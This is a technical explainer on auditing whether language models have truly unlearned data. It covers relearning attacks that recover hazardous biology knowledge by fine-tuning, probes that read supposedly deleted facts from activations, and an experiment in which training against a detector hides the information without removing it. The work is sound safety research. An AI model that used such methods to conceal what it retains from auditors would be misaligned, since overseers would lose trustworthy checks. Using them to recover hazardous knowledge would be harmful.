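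Filtered models can therefore still learn the information, given enough good training material. They can also use it without any training, and answered questions about a paper well when its abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking made models worse at this, so it complements filtering, but no combination of the two methods withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

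Filtering training data also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for removing behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes left models easier to manipulate. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise knowledge. Lee and colleagues' smaller-scale experiments with distillation into a fresh network are consistent with the part about knowledge.

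The filtered models are close to an ideal baseline for unlearning, but the filter may have missed some relevant documents, and by design it also removed many harmless ones. A filtered model may therefore lack general biology knowledge that a precisely unlearned model would keep, which could make it slower to learn the hazardous material.

One failed experiment also shows why testers need the baseline. The researchers tried to strengthen the filtered models by training them on deliberately false papers about biological threats, but this often raised their test scores. They suspect that the biology-sounding text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions, much as Phi-1.5 seems to have done on TOFU.

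### When resistance is enough

A developer may not need to remove information from a model to prevent misuse. If the information is harder to recover from the model than to find elsewhere, the model gives an attacker little help. However, Deeb and Roger warn that developers tend to overestimate how hard information is to recover, because they can test only the attacks they think of.

It also matters what relearning requires, because good training material is a greater obstacle to an attacker than extra fine-tuning steps. O'Brien and colleagues note that an attacker who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run several thousand more at little extra expense. Their own attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. By contrast, WMDP's data and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

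This argument is strong for a filtered model, because the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. It is much weaker for a model that still holds the knowledge, because training on general text, or on a few facts from the forget set, may be enough to recover the rest. A defence that has withstood every known attack can then fail when someone finds a better step size. If the model is open, that person can share the recovered weights, so the attack may need to succeed only once.

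A claim of resistance should therefore specify the attacker, the budget and the attacks tried. For example, a developer might report that 500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning on 1,000 biology papers, with the best of ten step sizes, left accuracy below 30%. Such a claim may be enough to justify releasing a model, but it can't show that the developer has complied with a request to delete Oda Brennick's obituary. Compliance depends on whether the document still influences the weights, however hard that influence is to detect.

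*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) illustrates this difference. The method trains a model to be uncertain about the forget set, and it did well against reworded questions, adversarial prompts and membership inference. That could satisfy a company whose users can only send the model prompts. But Toufikuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can fine-tune the model on the forget data can still recover much of it. BLADE also makes all its changes in LoRA matrices and leaves the original weights frozen, so a developer can switch the matrices off and get the original model back. They count this as an advantage, but for Brennick's family it would mean that the company still had everything the model had learned from the obituary.

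## Reading residual information from inside the model

Relearning tests need many training runs, and the training data may teach the model the answers the tester is looking for. A tester who has the model's weights can instead run the model on chosen questions, without further training, and look in its activations for the information that unlearning was meant to remove.

### How a linear probe works

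Suppose a tester wants to know whether an unlearned model still holds the birth years of 785 botanists, and simplifies the question to whether each was born before 1930. Testing this with a linear probe takes five steps:

1. Run the model on the same question about every botanist, such as "When was Oda Brennick born?"
2. Choose a layer and record its activations h at the last token of each question. In a model with eight billion parameters, h is typically a list of about 4,000 numbers.
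3. Label each botanist 1 if born before 1930 and 0 otherwise.
4. For 628 of the botanists, find weights w and a constant b that bring p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)) as close as possible to the labels.
5. Use the same w and b to predict the labels of the other 157, and count how many are right.

If the layer still represents earlier and later births differently, the probe will classify the withheld botanists more accurately than guessing would. Testers usually repeat the steps at every layer, because information can be readable in a network's middle layers but not in its final ones.

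### When the probe learns the answer itself

A probe's accuracy on its own training examples is not evidence that the model still holds the information, because a probe with about 4,000 adjustable weights can almost always fit any set of labels for only 628 botanists, including false ones.

Withheld examples don't always solve this. If the tester asks several questions about each botanist and splits the questions at random, the probe can learn Brennick's label from one question and recognize her name in another. To check for this, the tester can assign each botanist a label by coin toss, use it in every question about that botanist, and train a new probe. The model contains no information about the tosses, so any accuracy above 50% comes from what the probe learned in training. If a probe scores 80% with the true labels and 74% with random ones, the 80% is weak evidence that the model retains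 any of the information.

Random labels can't show whether a probe is using patterns in the real data. For example, botanists with old-fashioned first names were probably born earlier, and a probe can learn this from any model that represents names. As with catastrophic forgetting, the tester should therefore compare the probe's score with that of a second probe trained on a never-exposed model, because the second probe has the same chance to memorize labels and use names.

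### When the probe misses the answer

A linear probe can also miss information that the activations contain. Suppose two activations represent botanists born before 1930 as (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and all other botanists as (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The product of the two numbers is 1 for the first group and −1 for the second, but no straight line separates the groups. If all four combinations are equally common, the best-fitting linear probe assigns every botanist a probability of 50%.

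A probe also reads only the activations the model computes for a particular prompt, so it can miss information stored in the weights. In the toy model of the botanists, a probe finds nothing once the shared switch is off, although the weights still hold every answer.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, show how the opposite can happen, with activations that carry information the outputs don't. A language model's last step turns its activations into a score for each token, and then turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, so scores of (2, 1, 0) and (7, 6, 5) both give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the activations for earlier and later births differ only in a direction that raises all scores equally, the outputs are identical but a probe can separate the two groups perfectly. The paper proves that the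 information in the output is at most

ε² Var(μ)

where μ is the average position of the activations along that direction for each answer, and ε measures how unevenly a step in that direction changes the scores. The information in the activations doesn't depend on ε. This proves that outputs can hide information, but not that unlearning methods work this way.

To test unlearning methods, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained *generative probes*, which have to write out the answer. The probe for each layer was a copy of the model's output layer, trained to produce the right answers from the activations of the layer being probed. The researchers trained the probes on 80% of each forget set and tested them on the other 20%. The forget sets came from TOFU, MUSE's news articles, and WMDP's biology questions rewritten without answer options.

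On all three benchmarks, the probes recovered information that the unlearned models' outputs didn't reveal. For example, MUSE includes a question about when Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. A Llama 2 model that had unlearned the articles with NPO answered 2004, but a probe three layers below the last gave the right year, 2005. On WMDP, RMU had lower multiple-choice accuracy than NPO or SimNPO and had looked successful in earlier tests with linear probes, but the generative probe still recovered substantial information from its activations.

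These probes could have learned some of the answers themselves. The copied output layer of Llama 2 7B has about 131 million weights, while 80% of MUSE's 100 questions is only 80 training examples. TOFU has 20 questions about each forgotten author, so a random split puts questions about the same author in both parts. Reisizadeh and colleagues compared the unlearned models with the base model, not with a model that had never been exposed to the data, so the size of the leak is uncertain.

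### Separating old information from new

A probe can also detect information that unlearning added. A model that refuses questions about forgotten authors has to distinguish those authors from others, and a probe may pick up that distinction. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) compares the activations of the base and unlearned models, which can separate added information from information the base model already had.

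Let Y record whether a text belongs to the forget set, and let B and U be the base and unlearned models' activations on that text. Then

I(Y; B) = information only in B + shared information

I(Y; U) = information only in U + shared information

Goel and colleagues call the shared part *residual knowledge* and the part found only in B *unlearned knowledge*. To estimate the shared part, they train a linear probe on each model's last layer and push the two probes to make the same predictions. The estimate is the uncertainty about Y minus the probes' average prediction loss. These are the results in bits for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, with the sum added:

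| Method | Residual knowledge | Unlearned knowledge | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Never-exposed model | 0.002 | – | – |

The never-exposed model's score suggests that the probes weren't simply learning which authors belonged to the forget set. Residual knowledge also correlated with the success of later fine-tuning attacks in three model families, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.71, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a membership test based on output probabilities.

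However, the estimates contain errors. By the first equation, each sum should equal I(Y; B), which doesn't depend on the unlearning method. The sums differ by 0.26 bits, so at least one must be off by 0.13 bits or more, which is larger than the difference in residual knowledge between NPO and SimNPO.

The measure also tests for membership in the forget set rather than knowledge of the facts themselves. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is a lower bound, so although a high score is cause for concern, a low score is little evidence that the information is gone. RMU's low score might mean only that a linear probe was too simple to detect what remained.

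They also use the two probes to decide when a model should decline to answer. If the probes give a question probabilities p_B and p_U of belonging to the forget set, its risk score is

½(p_B + p_U)(1 − |p_B − p_U|)

The score is high when both probes are confident and agree. Declining high-risk questions raised the RMU model's forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83, but this filter removes nothing from the weights.

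### Distance from the base model

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, measure how far unlearning has moved a model's activations, without looking for any particular information. They run the same texts through the base and unlearned models. At each layer, they find the two directions in which the base model's activations vary most and compute each model's average position (x, y) along them. The *mean PCA distance* over L layers is

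(1/L) Σ √((x_unlearned − x_base)² + (y_unlearned − y_base)²)

If the average position in a two-layer model moves from (2, 1) to (5, 5) at one layer and does not move at the other, the distance is (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5.

Xu and colleagues use this measure, along with others, to study four regimes of forgetting. They call forgetting *catastrophic* if accuracy collapses on the retain set as well as the forget set, and *reversible* if brief relearning nearly restores accuracy on the forget set. In their main experiments, Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model, unlearned scientific abstracts and computer code.

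A single deletion request caused reversible, non-catastrophic forgetting. With the smallest step size, gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 65.4%, and relearning restored most of the loss. "Non-catastrophic" is a generous label, since accuracy on the retain set also fell by 11.5 percentage points. Repeated requests produced the other three regimes. Each accuracy column gives the percentages for the base, unlearned and relearned models:

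| Regime | Unlearning method | Forget set | Retain set | Distance after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, catastrophic | Gradient ascent, 100 requests | 78.9, 9.1, 80.0 | 65.5, 6.2, 65.0 | 11.5 |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | The same, with steps six times as large | 78.9, 0.05, 2.1 | 65.5, 0.0, 1.8 | 133.2 |
| Apparently irreversible, non-catastrophic | Gradient difference on selected weights, 50 requests | 78.9, 37.8, 46.9 | 65.5, 55.9, 58.3 | 11.8 |

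Accuracy after unlearning was very low in both gradient ascent runs, but the distance distinguished the model that could recover from the one that couldn't. The distances in the first and last rows, however, are almost the same despite opposite outcomes. This is at least partly because the first model relearned from the forget set, while the last had only half of the retain set. Xu and colleagues report that a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance in their main experiments, so "irreversible" here partly reflects the attacker's lack of forget-set data.

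The distance also has no common scale. Qwen3-14B recovered from a distance of 40.4, with accuracy on the forget set rising from 48.4% to 77.0%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy rose only from 20.6% to 43.6% after NPO had moved the model by 1.26, but from 0% to 77.2% after gradient ascent had moved it by 2.56.

Accuracy on abstracts and code measures memory only roughly, because a model that had never seen these documents would still predict many of their tokens correctly. Some of the recovery after a general collapse is therefore probably the return of ordinary language skills.

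The change in a layer's average activation after unlearning is also weak evidence about whether individual facts remain. Suppose a layer represents botanists born before 1930 as 1 and an equal number born later as −1, so the average is 0. If unlearning adds 10 to every value, the average moves by 10, but the values 11 and 9 still separate the groups. If unlearning instead sets every value to 0, the average doesn't move, but the layer no longer distinguishes the groups.

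### Reading words from the middle layers

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, look for the missing answer itself. They ask an unlearned model about a forgotten author without naming the author, and record activations h from a range of middle and later layers. They then estimate which tokens those activations favour:

z = W · norm(Jh)

J is the *Jacobian lens*, a matrix that describes how a small change at one layer affects a later layer, averaged over ordinary text. The function norm is the model's usual rescaling, and W is the matrix that turns activations into token scores. The answer counts as accessible if any part of the author's name is among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any layer and position checked.

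Song and colleagues leave out questions on which the model's output reveals the name. Let A be the share of the remaining questions with an accessible answer. Their measure is

J-Access = (A_unlearned − A_never-exposed) / (A_base − A_never-exposed)

A J-Access score of 0 means the unlearned model matches the never-exposed model, and a score of 1 means it matches the base model. If the shares are 30% for the unlearned model, 10% for the never-exposed model and 60% for the base model, J-Access is 0.4.

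They applied the measure to 398 public models that had unlearned a tenth of TOFU's authors using one of eight methods. In 85% of these models, the names were accessible more often than in the never-exposed model, and the difference was statistically significant in 73%. The median J-Access was 0.69. The signal was absent for similar authors the models had never seen, which suggests the lens was not producing the names on its own.

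Song and colleagues also compared J-Access with the *Unlearning Depth Score* (UDS), which Lee, Kim and Jo introduced in 2026. UDS uses *activation patching*, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another and measure how the output changes. A higher UDS means deeper deletion. The rank correlation between J-Access and UDS was −0.72, so models with more accessible names generally showed shallower deletion. The two techniques are very different, so their agreement is good evidence that both detect something real.

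Some internal measures disagree. The median J-Access was 0.88 for RMU and 0.00 for NPO, whereas Goel and colleagues found less residual knowledge after RMU than after NPO. The two studies used different models and looked for different information, so both results could be right. But an unlearning method that scores low on one measure may not score low on another.

### Predicting recovery for models but not for facts

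Song and colleagues then trained some of the unlearned models on questions about some of the forgotten authors and tested them on the rest. They counted a withheld answer as revived if its overlap with the right answer rose from less than half of the base model's overlap to at least half. They then subtracted the revival rate of a model that had never been exposed to the forgotten authors but received the same training.

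Models with higher J-Access recovered more, with a rank correlation of 0.35. The correlation was 0.45 among models unlearned by the same method, and 0.71 when the measure also included words from the answers rather than only names. Models with higher J-Access also recovered in fewer steps (a correlation of −0.70). Among models that had passed a lenient output test, however, the correlation with recovery was only 0.18. Testers most need an internal measure for these models, since output tests already expose the others.

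J-Access could not predict which facts would return after relearning. Song and colleagues calculated the probability that a fact that returned had a higher score than one that didn't, where 0.5 is chance. It was 0.504 in the analysis they had planned in advance and 0.555 in another version. The probability the model gave to the right answer before relearning was a slightly better predictor, at 0.582.

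They suggest that unlearning mostly blocks a pathway that many facts share, and relearning reopens it. In the toy model with one switch for all botanists, a reading could show how easily the switch would turn back on, but it would give little information about Brennick. A developer can therefore use J-Access to help compare whole models, but not to certify that one person's birth year is gone.

### Training against the measure

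If accessible answers predict recovery, a developer might try to prevent recovery by training a model to lower its J-Access. Song and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty to the unlearning loss. The table compares the resulting models with others whose UDS indicated deep or shallow deletion:

| Model | J-Access | UDS | Revival rate after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 28% |
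| Penalty of 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 35% |
| Penalty of 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 39% |
| Gradient difference, deep | 0.09 | 0.97 | 3% |
| Gradient difference, shallow | 0.62 | 0.34 | 80% |
| RMU, deep | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0% |
| RMU, shallow | 0.59 | 0.17 | 70% |

The penalty lowered J-Access but increased recovery, while UDS barely changed. Training had apparently made the names harder for the lens to detect without removing the information that made recovery possible. Song and colleagues therefore advise developers to use internal measures only as independent checks, unless they have confirmed that training against a measure also reduces recovery. The experiment used only three random seeds per setting, and the drop in J-Access was modest.

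Reisizadeh and colleagues report a better outcome from training against probes. Their method, PARS, minimizes

L = L_forget + αL_retain − βL_probe

where L_probe is the average loss of the best generative probes at several layers. Raising it makes the forget set harder to read from the activations. After 75 steps of relearning on MUSE, the score for reproducing deleted articles was 26.8, compared with 41.3 for NPO with sharpness-aware minimization. The score for answering questions about the articles was 45.3, compared with 50.1. These are reductions of 35% and 10%, although the paper's text claims 61% and 19%. On TOFU, PARS did no better than ordinary NPO after relearning.

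The contrast with J-Access may arise because PARS is designed to defeat the best available probe for the current weights, so evading one fixed probe isn't enough. But PARS can leave its own trace. On TOFU, it scored −104.6 on a membership test, compared with −1.8 for the base model and between −3.1 and −6.3 for the other methods. Such an extreme score could reveal which texts the developer tried to delete, although the paper treats lower scores as better.

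### What a low reading is worth

Once a detector exists, using it takes much less computation than relearning, which requires training the model with many combinations of data, step size and training length. Using a detector also injects little information. J-Access uses the right answers only for scoring, and its lens comes from ordinary text. Generative probes, however, train on answers from the forget set, so they need a stricter control. Both J-Access and a properly controlled probe also need a never-exposed model, which takes a lot of computation to produce for facts from pretraining.

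If a detector finds Brennick's birth year in an unlearned model much more reliably than in never-exposed ones, the unlearned model still carries information about it. To interpret a failure, the tester has to know how often the detector finds information that is certainly present. Deeb and Roger's model with frozen layers could serve as a test case, because it retained the birthdays even though its answers mostly didn't reveal them.

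Suppose a detector finds 40% of the facts in such a model. If another model contained ten facts hidden in the same way, and the detector's successes were independent, the chance that it would miss all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. Finding none would then be strong evidence against that kind of hiding. A detector that found only 5% of the known facts would miss all ten 60% of the time.

These calculations apply only to information hidden in the same way as in the test case. A detector that works on frozen layers may fail on a model trained to evade it, as Song and colleagues' penalty experiment suggests. It may also fail if the year is stored in the model's weights but never reaches the activations.
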